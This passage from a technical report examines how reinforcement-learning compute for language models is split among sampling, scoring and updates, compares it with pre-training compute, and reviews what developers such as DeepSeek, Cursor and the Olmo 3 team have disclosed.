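More fundamentally, the compute figures and the success rates come from different online methods. The compute comparison uses GRPO, while the online result in the main LIBERO comparison comes from PPO, which succeeded in 98.0% of attempts against 97.1% for the offline method. PPO also trains a critic, and it may have needed more or fewer attempts than GRPO to reach that level, so the 175 hours can't be treated as the compute needed to gain the extra 0.9 percentage points.

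On a physical robot, the number of new attempts could matter more than any of these ratios. The offline method needs no new attempts during training, while an online method would need the robot, and usually a person beside it, for every attempt. GPU-hours and FLOP would not measure that difference.

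## What a single total leaves out, and whether it matters

Different divisions of computation among sampling, scoring and updates can add up to the same total, so a total doesn't show how much went to each. Wilhelm and Kao recommend that developers report the division too. The argument for doing so is that the division affects how good the trained model is even at a fixed total, so readers need it to understand why results differ. Establishing that effect takes experiments, and few have tested it directly.

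### Different runs with the same total

The example run uses 1.28×10^21 FLOP to sample 4 million rollouts, check them with a simple program and train on each one once. With the same policy and rollout length, that total could also pay for quite different runs:

| Run | Rollouts sampled | Rollouts used in updates | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train once on every rollout | 4.0 million | 4.0 million | 0.75 |
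| Discard three-quarters before the update | 9.1 million | 2.3 million | 0.43 |
| Train twice on every rollout | 2.3 million | 2.3 million, twice each | 0.86 |
| Have a 32-billion-parameter judge read every rollout | 2.0 million | 2.0 million | 0.375 |

A reader can't tell from the total alone which of these runs took place, but often could by also knowing the recipe. For example, ρ is 0.75 for a policy of any size if the developer trains all the weights once on every rollout, uses no extra passes and scores with a simple program. A published division of the total is therefore most informative when the recipe is secret, or when the run discards, repeats or scores rollouts in amounts that only a log can show.

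### Wilhelm and Kao's experiments

Wilhelm and Kao tested whether it matters how compute is divided when the total stays the same. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on Polaris-53K, a collection of mathematics problems. Each model generated two rollouts of up to 2,048 tokens per problem. They trained only LoRA adapters, in nine sizes.

The runs fell into three bands, with roughly equal compute within each band. The names of the bands suggest totals of 1.1, 1.8 and 2.4×10^16 FLOP, so even the largest was about 50,000 times smaller than the example run. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 46 to 140 steps, depending on the band and the adapter. The 7-billion-parameter model uses more compute per token, so with the same compute it trained for only about 10 to 30 steps.

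With the 3-billion-parameter policy, Wilhelm and Kao also compared five reward systems. A sparse reward checked only the final answer. A structured reward added points for formatting, and a dense one gave partial credit for numerically close answers. A "proxy" process reward combined the final answer with a signal about the reasoning that took little compute. The fifth used a real process reward model with 7 billion parameters. The comparison took 135 runs, 27 for each system.

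They then judged the results by the reward each system gave during training, accuracy on 500 test problems, and a separate judge's scores for reasoning quality. The last two comparisons use runs labelled a40, a100 and a180. The paper describes a100 as "mid-update" and a180 as "high-update" but doesn't give the value of ρ for either.

| Scoring system | ρ of the run with the best training reward | Best test accuracy | Most accurate setting | Setting the judge scored highest |
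|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.719 | 0.708 | a180 | not tested |
| Structured | 0.720 | 0.698 | a40 and a180 | not tested |
| Dense | 0.719 | 0.702 | a180 | a100 |
| Proxy process reward | 0.448–0.452 | 0.708 | a180 | a100 |
| Process reward model | 0.440–0.444 | 0.714 | a180 | a100 |

Wilhelm and Kao conclude that the best division (the value of ρ) depends on the model, the scoring system and the measure of success.

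### Noise and bookkeeping

The accuracies are too close together to rank the scoring systems. With 500 problems and an accuracy of about 0.7, the standard error is about 0.02. The gap between the best and worst systems in the table is 0.016, or eight problems. For the structured reward, the lowest and highest settings tied for first place, which is much easier to explain if the differences are mostly noise than if the division has a strong effect.

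The judge's preference for a100 is a little more consistent, as that setting came first in all three comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.021. But if the settings were equally good, the same one would still come first in all three about one time in nine, and the experiments used few random seeds.

The much larger shift in ρ, from 0.72 to 0.44, probably comes from the accounting. By the formula in the paper's appendix, with the usual 2 and 6 FLOP per parameter, adding a 7-billion-parameter scorer to a 3-billion-parameter run lowers ρ from 0.72 to 0.43 even if the policy samples and learns exactly as before. Wilhelm and Kao caution that the lower figure isn't evidence that process reward models need less learning.

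A more basic problem is that, under the same formula, the experiments may hardly have varied ρ. Adding steps doesn't change ρ, because it increases sampling and updates by the same proportion. With rule-based scoring, the size of the policy cancels out. Adapter size does affect ρ, but increasing it from negligible to a tenth of the policy's parameters only raises ρ from 0.718 to 0.722. Unless the runs trained on a different number of tokens than they sampled, every run with a rule-based reward, including the best, had a ρ of about 0.72.

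A statistical test in the paper supports the same conclusion. Wilhelm and Kao fitted several curves relating reward to ρ and checked how well each predicted runs left out of the fit. A constant, which ignores ρ, predicted those runs best. They attribute this to noise and to mixing different model and adapter sizes. They also used the pilot runs to choose larger adapters for a second round, but the second round didn't improve on the best reward from the first.

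The experiments used two rollouts per problem throughout, although that number would have been natural to vary. With a reward of 0 or 1, GRPO learns from a pair only if one attempt succeeds and the other fails, which happens at most half the time on average. The experiments show clearly how much of a budget a scorer can take up, but they provide little evidence that one way of dividing it trains a better model than another.

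### Rollouts per problem

There is much stronger evidence that the way a developer uses a fixed sampling budget matters. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, report experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours on H200 chips. They measured sampling compute in rollouts and split it into three factors:

total rollouts = problems per step × rollouts per problem × steps

In their main experiments, Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two sets of mathematics problems, one easy and one hard. Before this training, the model solved the easy problems in 30–60% of attempts and the hard ones in at most about 6%. They tried between 8 and 2,048 rollouts per problem, and between 32 and 1,024 problems per step.

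With few rollouts per problem, the model improved quickly and then levelled off, while with more it started slowly but kept improving for longer. The best number of rollouts per problem therefore rose with the compute budget, up to about 512 on the easy set, where raising it as far as 2,048 brought no further gain. On the hard set the best number levelled off sooner, and 512 rollouts gave a worse final result than fewer did. Cheng and colleagues suggest that using many rollouts per problem on the hard set puts too much compute into problems the model never solves.

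On the easy set, varying the number of rollouts per problem changed the validation score by up to 9.2%, while varying the number of problems per step changed it by up to 1.9%. On the hard set, the figures were 3.1% and 2.2%, respectively.

The best choice also depended on the goal. On easy problems, larger groups were most useful for getting all four test answers right, while smaller groups were enough for getting at least one right. On hard problems, the reverse was true. With a smaller training set of 500 easy problems instead of 6,000, the best number of rollouts levelled off at 256, and using 512 led to overfitting.

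These differences wouldn't show up in ρ. On the project's website, Cheng and colleagues explain that they treat sampling as the whole budget because update compute grows in proportion to it. Suppose the example run used 128 rollouts per problem instead of 16 and ran for 125 steps instead of 1,000. It would still sample 4 million rollouts, use 1.28×10^21 FLOP and have a ρ of 0.75. Given the evidence above, the resulting model could easily be better or worse. A developer who reported the total and ρ, but not the group size and number of steps, would leave out the choice that mattered most in these experiments.

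Smaller changes in group size seem to matter less. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a larger study from Meta and several universities, tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 rollouts per problem while keeping the total per step constant, and the results barely changed. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) used 256 rollouts per step and found that 32 problems with 8 rollouts each was the best or close to the best division across several models. Both results are consistent with those of Cheng and colleagues, who tested a far wider range and found that large groups helped mainly at large budgets.

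### Reusing rollouts

Replay is a more direct test of how compute is divided between sampling and updates, because training again on stored rollouts raises ρ. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* compares replay with ordinary GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter policy after the same amount of update compute. With replay, average accuracy was 0.75 percentage points higher, and the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts was 2.5 points higher. The replay run had sampled fewer new tokens by then, so its total compute was lower.

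These gains are modest and come from three random seeds. Simpler forms of replay did not consistently improve the policy. The successful version prioritized rollouts whose scores differed most from their group's average and dropped old ones. Raising ρ was therefore not enough, because the choice of rollouts also mattered, and two runs with the same ρ could differ in that choice.

Other results suggest that reuse can save a lot of sampling. Gholipour and colleagues' method, POPO, replaces groups that provide no learning signal with stored ones. It matched methods that generate extra rollouts while using about 30% of their rollout budget. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) also reports matching or beating GRPO on mathematics and coding with fewer samples. But Cheng and colleagues found that repeated updates on the same data led to overfitting and made results harder to predict.

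The division of compute between sampling and updates can affect the result in at least some runs. It is unclear how large the effect usually is. Gholipour and colleagues note that nobody has used the same rollout budget to compare replay with filtering problems before sampling.

### When one number is enough

The best evidence that a single total can be useful comes from the Meta study. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether the early part of a run predicts the rest. They fitted this curve to the policy's pass rate on problems held out of training:

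pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours. R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches as compute increases. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

In the study's largest run, B was about 1.7. According to the formula, such a run achieves 24% of its eventual gain at half of C_mid, 76% at twice C_mid and 98% at ten times C_mid. Most of the benefit of adding compute has therefore gone well before performance reaches the ceiling, and early results can look unpromising even when the ceiling is high.

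This run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours with a recipe called ScaleRL. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. This fit predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the rest of the run followed the curve closely. A fit to the whole run gave a ceiling of 0.655. The difference is within the expected error, since the ceilings of three repeated smaller runs varied by about ±0.015. The method also worked for a larger mixture-of-experts model, where a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

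One compute figure can be enough for a developer deciding whether to continue a run. But the prediction holds for a fixed model, dataset and recipe, and a fixed recipe largely fixes how compute is divided between sampling and updates. In the runs on 80 GPUs, for instance, 64 always did the sampling and 16 the updates. A curve fitted to one such recipe can't show what would have happened with a different division.

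Some recipes in the study levelled off at much lower performance than others, so equal compute totals do not necessarily produce equal models. Calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Allowing rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling. The mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

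The 32-bit result weakens the case for using ρ to explain why results differ. The change affects a small part of the calculation and leaves the numbers of rollouts and updates the same, so a report of sampling, scoring and update compute would be almost identical with and without it. Its effect also depends on the rest of the recipe. After Khatri and colleagues had combined all their preferred settings, reversing this one made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model.

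Khatri and colleagues found that letting the sampling chips work continuously, instead of in separate batches, made training much more efficient but left the performance ceiling about the same. They attribute the efficiency gain to less idle time. Part of that gain would disappear if compute were measured in FLOP rather than GPU-hours, because idle chips add GPU-hours but no FLOP.

### Who needs to know the division

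How much readers need the division depends on how they will use the figures. A forecaster extending the curve of a single recipe can manage with the total. A researcher trying to explain why one method did better than another needs the division and much else, including the group size, number of steps, rollout length, number formats and training problems. With the division alone, the researcher may wrongly conclude that a difference in ρ caused the difference in performance.

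Splitting the total by stage is most useful to someone checking the total. If a developer has left a judge model out, separate figures for sampling, scoring and updates would reveal the omission. They would also help an outsider estimate chip time, because the stages use chips so differently.

This reason for reporting the division holds even if no one finds a best value of ρ, and even if ρ doesn't help predict performance, as in the fits by Wilhelm and Kao.

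### Whether reinforcement learning compute can join the pre-training total

The same question arises when a developer adds reinforcement learning compute to pre-training compute. The sum is valid as a count of arithmetic. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts the passes in GRPO and converts them into an equivalent amount of ordinary training, then compares mixtures in which reinforcement learning takes 20%, 50% or 80% of the same budget.

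The sum is harder to defend as a measure of capability. The essay on compute thresholds by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI argues that training for reasoning improves a model far more per FLOP than further pre-training. Its main example is OpenAI's o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% for GPT-4o to 77% for o1-high on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The essay estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of extra pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

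Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. He compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model use 100 times as much compute to answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times as much compute to match the improvement from a hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer.

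A literal reading of the o1 scores gives a factor of about 4,000 rather than 10,000. In a later chart for o1 and o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training, which supports the higher figure.

Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pre-training. Earlier studies suggest that a hundredfold increase in training compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, has about the same effect as a thousandfold increase in answering compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as answering does, its compute would have to grow a millionfold to match one GPT generation. The estimate is very sensitive to that ratio. If reinforcement learning needs only one and a half times as many, the required growth falls to about 32,000-fold.

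### Why both claims can be true

The essay is about the value of the next FLOP, while Ord writes about the value of the next tenfold increase in compute. When little reinforcement learning has been done, a tenfold increase takes few FLOP, so each FLOP can be very productive even if the whole increase achieves little.

Suppose each tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds P points to a benchmark score, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds L points, and the gains simply add up. Then

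value of one more reinforcement learning FLOP / value of one more pre-training FLOP = (L / P) × (pre-training compute / reinforcement learning compute)

Ord estimates that six tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute match two in pre-training compute, so L / P is one-third. If reinforcement learning has used 1% as much compute as pre-training, one more FLOP of it helps about 33 times as much as one more FLOP of pre-training. At 10%, it helps 3.3 times as much. The two are equal when reinforcement learning reaches a third of pre-training compute, and beyond that, pre-training is the better use of the next FLOP. So the essay's claim about o1 holds even on Ord's pessimistic figures.

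Ord makes a similar point about total training compute. If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold from 1% of pre-training compute, the total rises by about 9%. If it starts equal to pre-training compute, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

The Google DeepMind and Epoch AI writers suggest that a summed total could understate capabilities even more as reasoning training takes a larger share of compute. On Ord's curve, however, the return on each FLOP falls as that share grows, so the total would understate capabilities less. Settling this disagreement would require training curves from newer models, but Ord's comparisons stop at GPT-5, released in August 2025.

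The two sides also differ on which gains to credit to training. The essay's scores for o1-high include the benefit of much longer answers. Ord compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier model at different answer lengths and finds that most of the improvement came from writing about 30 times as many tokens. Reinforcement learning made those long answers useful, but the developer pays for the extra tokens every time someone uses the model. Crediting the whole gain to training compute makes each training FLOP look more productive than it would with answer length held constant.

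The amount of training compute is itself uncertain. The essay also cites DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which went from 10% to 71% on AIME, and puts its reinforcement learning at a fifth of its base model's pre-training compute. Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75%, based on 100,000 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning usually uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, so its share of FLOP should be even lower than its share of hours, and the difference in units doesn't explain the gap. The gain per FLOP could differ by a factor of five or more, depending on which figure is right.

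Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies directly to Ord, pointing out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the original o1 chart and that the slopes are based on few data points. It also cites the study by Khatri and colleagues, in which ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's. If a better recipe doubled the slope in Ord's comparison, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to a hundredfold increase. The ScaleRL experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's, so they don't establish that this happened, but they are a good reason not to treat Ord's factor as a constant.

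### Information per FLOP

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord also gives a theoretical reason to expect poor returns from reinforcement learning. For most of pre-training, the model can learn about 3 bits of information from each token. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, a whole rollout gives at most one bit, however long it is. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning therefore provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information for the same computation.

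The example run's 4 million rollouts could provide at most 4 million bits. At 3 bits per token, pre-training would provide the same amount from 1.3 million tokens, using about 6.4×10^16 FLOP. By this measure, the example run is 20,000 times less efficient than pre-training.

But learning more bits of information doesn't necessarily raise a benchmark score, because much of what a model learns from ordinary text has no bearing on mathematics, while a signal that a proof or program works is directly relevant. Ord acknowledges this, and adds that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn and that partial credit can provide more than one bit. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skills, so a benchmark in the trained subject can improve greatly while unrelated abilities don't. If so, the same run could have a high return per FLOP on AIME and a low one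 on a broad set of tasks.

The information estimate also doesn't fully explain the shallow curve. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient, its curve on a logarithmic axis would shift right but keep the same slope. For the slope to fall, efficiency has to fall during training. Longer rollouts could cause this. If their length grows in proportion to the number of steps, 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope if progress depends on the logarithm of the number of steps.

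### No fixed exchange rate

Chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that no single weight would make reinforcement learning FLOPs and pre-training FLOPs comparable in a weighted sum. Models with more pre-training started reinforcement learning at a higher level and also improved faster during it, so the value of a reinforcement learning FLOP depends on the pre-training that came before. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

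From these results, Shen and colleagues calculated the best division of compute for models they hadn't trained. As total compute grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reaches a different result with a mathematical model that also includes supervised fine-tuning. In this model, the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls, and it is larger when the fine-tuning demonstrations contain more errors.

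The weight would also depend on how performance is measured. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning steadily raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt, but for the larger models it barely changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes slightly lowered it. More pre-training often raised that second chance more. A reinforcement learning FLOP could therefore deserve more weight than a pre-training FLOP on the first measure and almost none on the second, even for the same puzzles.

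## What developers have published about post-training compute

For most leading commercial models, developers have not published compute figures for either pre-training or reinforcement learning. Some developers give only a ratio between the two, others give GPU-hours, and a few give figures for each stage of training.

### Commercial models with no usable figures

OpenAI has published almost nothing that would let an outsider calculate GPT-5.6's post-training compute. According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, OpenAI did not disclose the models' parameter count, architecture or training methods in any detail. OpenAI did say that reinforcement learning rewarded reasoning that led to successful output, so training must have included sampling, scoring and updates. But even if the token count were known,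 it couldn't be converted to FLOP without a parameter count.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of an annual assessment, found that training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The average company scored 40 out of 100 overall, down from 58 a year earlier. The fall partly reflects stricter criteria for several of the 100 indicators, and four of the 13 companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, were new to the index (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* describes the entire industry as "systemically opaque" about training compute. It adds that Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model and that Google published its Gemini 2.5 report late.

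Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models on which it based developers' scores, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 3, all of which now have successors. OpenAI and Google submitted their own reports, while the index team compiled those on Anthropic and xAI.

### Ratios without totals

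Some developers reveal how post-training compares with pre-training but not how much compute either took. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further for this coding model than for Composer 1, starting from the same pre-trained model, and that post-training took more compute than pre-training the base model. If nearly all of that post-training compute went to reinforcement learning, Composer 1's reinforcement learning took at least 5% as much compute as pre-training.

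Cursor's announcement doesn't name the base model or give a unit for compute. If Cursor compared GPU-hours, post-training could still have taken far fewer operations than pre-training, because chips do much less computation per hour during sampling.

Cursor reports that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning. The other 15% went into the base model, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had already trained and released. Cursor's own training therefore took about 5.7 times as much compute as training the base model. The share used for reinforcement learning is unclear, because "additional training" can include more pre-training. Cursor gave Composer 2, which has the same base, a further round of pre-training on code before reinforcement learning.

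Cursor is also training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute of Composer 2.5. A training compute figure for Kimi K2.5, the base model, would be enough to convert all these ratios into FLOP estimates. For example, if Kimi K2.5 took 5×10^24 FLOP and Cursor's percentages refer to operations, Cursor's own training of Composer 2.5 took about 2.8×10^25 FLOP and the next model would take about 3.3×10^26.

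*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage that used 16 GPUs for sampling and 8 for updates. Sampling therefore accounted for two-thirds of the stage's GPU-hours, but calculating the number of hours also requires the run's duration.

### GPU-hours for whole stages

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training the model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. At the report's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to about $5.6 million, DeepSeek's best-known cost figure, and post-training accounts for $10,000 of it.

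The compute reported for V3's post-training is very small because it leaves out training done earlier on other models. DeepSeek used its R1 series, which it had trained to reason, to teach V3 some of the same ability. The 5,000 GPU-hours can't include the training of R1-Zero, the first model in that series, since Wolfe puts its reinforcement learning alone at 100,000 GPU-hours. The 0.2% figure may be accurate, but it would be badly misleading as a normal share for post-training.

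In Reflection's Beam, an open-weight model from 2026, reinforcement learning took more chip time than pre-training. From the figures in *Beam Model Technical Report*, a reader can calculate both:

pre-training = 21.9 days × 24 × 6,144 chips ≈ 3.2 million GPU-hours

reinforcement learning = 28 days × 24 × 10,500 chips ≈ 7 million GPU-hours

Both stages used GB300 chips, so their hours are comparable. During reinforcement learning, 3.9 to 5.4 times as many chips did sampling as updates, so sampling took roughly 80–84% of the 7 million hours. This total is approximate because the report rounds the run to four weeks. The total also excludes supervised fine-tuning and the final stage, in which Reflection merged two specialist models into one.

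Reinforcement learning could have taken more than twice the GPU-hours of Beam's pre-training but substantially fewer operations. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP by the usual rule. Reinforcement learning produced over 100 million rollouts. If they averaged 20,000 tokens and the policy learned once from each, sampling and updates took 3.7×10^23 FLOP, or 11% of pre-training. If they averaged 100,000 tokens, the share rises to 56%. Knowing the total tokens sampled would narrow this range considerably.

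### Hours, tokens and energy for each stage

In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) give perhaps the fullest account of any language model's post-training. They measured the Olmo 3 models, which come in two sizes and two variants: Think, which writes out its reasoning, and Instruct, which answers more directly. For each final reinforcement learning run, they report the hours spent on sampling and on updates, and the number of tokens used in the updates. The last two columns below are calculated from 6 × N × tokens, where N is the number of parameters, and the H100's 16-bit peak of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second.

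| Run | Sampling (GPU-hours) | Updates (GPU-hours) | Tokens in updates | Update compute (FLOP) | Utilisation in updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 4,880 | 4,880 | 8.7 billion | 3.7×10^20 | 2.1% |
| 32B Think | 68,500 | 27,400 | 18.7 billion | 3.6×10^21 | 3.7% |
| 7B Instruct | 3,305 | 472 | 0.68 billion | 2.9×10^19 | 1.7% |
| 32B Instruct | 2,853 | 2,853 | 0.56 billion | 1.1×10^20 | 1.1% |

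Even the updates used only 1–4% of the chips' capacity, mainly because the update chips spent most of their time waiting for rollouts.

For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, sampling and updates took 95,900 GPU-hours, or 9% of the 1.05 million used for pre-training. If the policy sampled only the tokens it trained on, sampling and updates took 4.8×10^21 FLOP, about 0.5% of the pre-training total. The true share is somewhat higher because the developers discarded groups of rollouts that carried no learning signal, but it would be only about 0.6% even if they discarded half of the sampled tokens. A developer could therefore honestly report the same run as 9% of pre-training compute in GPU-hours or about 0.5% in FLOP.

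In the same model's post-training after the shared fine-tuning stage, sampling took 71% of the GPU-hours but 87% of the energy, because each chip used for sampling drew about 600 watts, while each chip used for updates drew 130–220. Morrison and colleagues also found that this part of post-training used 17 times as much energy for the Think model as for the Instruct model of the same size.

Detailed figures also let readers check one account against another. *Olmo 3* describes four fine-tuning runs, each using 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or 9,216 GPU-hours per run. Morrison and colleagues list similar figures, 9,015 and 9,055, for the two runs whose results the developers merged. The reinforcement learning figures don't match as well. The developers continued their best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think. That comes to about 113,000 GPU-hours, more than the 95,900 that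 Morrison and colleagues list for the 32-billion-parameter Think model. But the initial release's final runs lasted only about five days, far too short to use 95,900 GPU-hours on the same number of GPUs. Perhaps only one account includes lost time, or the two accounts differ in which runs they count as final rather than experimental.

Stage-by-stage figures exist for robot models too. *DRILL* (2026), which trains robot policies with the help of a world model, reports 17,040 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H20 chips:

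- 7,200 to pre-train the world model
- 4,800 for GRPO on imagined attempts
- 3,840 for an outer loop that runs the policy in a simulator and calculates further gradients
- 1,200 for evaluation

The table also marks which phases competing methods need. A developer who already has a system built with one of those methods can add the new method with only the 3,840 hours of the outer loop. The table doesn't separate sampling from updates, because the GRPO phase and the outer loop each contain both.

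These figures don't quite fit the stated schedule. The GRPO phase and the outer loop each used 16 chips on a 24-chip cluster, so they couldn't have run at the same time on separate chips. If they ran one after the other, following pre-training on all 24 chips, the work would have taken 35 days, not the roughly four weeks reported. The gap is small, and a reader given only the total of 17,040 hours couldn't have noticed it.

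| Model | What the developer disclosed | What a reader can recover |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | That it used reinforcement learning | No amount |
| Composer 1.5 | Post-training exceeded pre-training | A ratio above 1, in an unknown unit |
| Composer 2.5 | 85% of compute went into further training | 5.7 times the base model's compute |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPU-hours, with post-training as one item | 5,000 GPU-hours, without the models that taught it |
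| Beam | Chips, duration, rollouts and division of chips | About 7 million GPU-hours, mostly sampling |
| Olmo 3 Think | Hours and energy by stage, tokens in updates | Update operations, utilisation and chip time |

### How Epoch AI filled the gaps

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the reinforcement learning compute of three reasoning models from the information each developer had published. Its methods differed between models, and some are more reliable than others.

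The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 is about 6×10^23 FLOP for about 2 trillion generated tokens, roughly 20% of the compute used to pre-train the base model. That is about 3×10^11 FLOP per token, or about 8 FLOP per token for each of the model's 37 billion active parameters, which is the usual count for sampling plus updates.

The estimated cost is about $1 million, which at $2 per GPU-hour would buy 500,000 hours, five times the 100,000 reported for R1-Zero. In 100,000 GPU-hours, H800 chips could perform at most 3.6×10^23 FLOP at their 16-bit peak, or 5.4×10^23 at their 8-bit peak. At a more realistic 10% of the 16-bit peak, they would perform 3.6×10^22 FLOP, about 1% of pre-training compute. For the 20% figure to be correct, R1's reinforcement learning must have used several times as much compute as R1-Zero's.

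NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra has a firmer starting point, since Epoch AI attributes a figure of 140,000 H100-hours to NVIDIA itself. Rounding the chip's peak to 10^15 FLOP per second and assuming 30% utilisation gives

140,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.30 = 1.5×10^23 FLOP

This is less than 1% of the 4×10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B, from which NVIDIA developed its model. Epoch AI acknowledges that utilisation could differ in reinforcement learning. At 5% utilisation, still higher than in any of the Olmo 3 updates, the total would be 2.5×10^22 FLOP.

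For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the calculation starts from the training recipe, which had 90 steps with 64 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. At 10,000 tokens per rollout,

tokens = 90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 = 4.6×10^8

update compute = 6 × (14×10^9) × (4.6×10^8) ≈ 4×10^19 FLOP

This calculation leaves out sampling, which the R1 estimate appears to include. Adding sampling at 2 FLOP per parameter per token raises the total to 5.2×10^19 FLOP. The figure of 10,000 tokens is a guess read off the middle of a graph, and the total is proportional to it. Neither problem matters much for the comparison with R1, whose estimate is more than 10,000 times larger.

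As with DeepSeek-V3, the small totals for the NVIDIA and Microsoft models leave out some compute-intensive learning that had already taken place in another company's model. Before reinforcement learning, NVIDIA fine-tuned its model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini.

Epoch AI labels such estimates in its database by their uncertainty. With 90% confidence, the true value lies within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. An estimate for a pre-trained model usually still counts as confident if the developer discloses everything except utilisation. For reinforcement learning, utilisation could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 20%, so an estimate based on the middle of that range could be off by more than a factor of 4 even if the developer had published the exact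 chip type and hours.

### The chart with the undefined axis

When OpenAI announced o3, it presented a chart of AIME scores against compute. The chart showed the final version of o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters didn't explain what kind of compute the axis measured.

Epoch AI argues that the compute axis on OpenAI's chart of o1 and o3 AIME scores almost certainly shows reinforcement learning compute rather than total training compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%. If the axis showed totals and o3's training took 10^25 FLOP, that early version would have taken 10^21 FLOP, including pre-training, which is about 300 times less than GPT-3 took in 2020. A model trained with so little compute would hardly have solved any AIME problems. OpenAI would also have had to train a series of models with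 barely any pre-training just to draw the chart.

This is a convincing argument about which stage the axis covers, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI counted within that stage. The axis might show operations or GPU-hours, and it might exclude scoring, so the ratio for all the computation in that stage could differ from ten.

Converting the tenfold ratio to an absolute figure for o3 requires an estimate for o1. Epoch AI suggests that R1 could serve as a baseline for o1 because their benchmark scores were similar, but warns that the models may differ in size and training efficiency. Using the estimate of 6×10^23 FLOP for R1, o3's reinforcement learning would have taken 6×10^24 FLOP. The lower estimate of 3.6×10^22 FLOP, based on R1-Zero's hours at 10% utilisation, would put o3's at 3.6×10^23 FLOP, about one-seventeenth as much.

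Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a January 2025 essay that all companies were still spending little on reinforcement learning. He wrote that raising the amount from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and that companies were working towards spending hundreds of millions or billions. Epoch AI converts "hundreds of millions" into more than 10^26 FLOP, using the cost of pre-training DeepSeek-V3. The same money would buy fewer operations in reinforcement learning. If utilisation were a third of V3's, for example, the figure would be closer to 3×10^25 FLOP.

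### What later disclosures add

The same 2025 article predicted that if reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the total compute of the largest training runs within about a year. Its growth would then slow to about fourfold per year, the growth rate of overall training compute.

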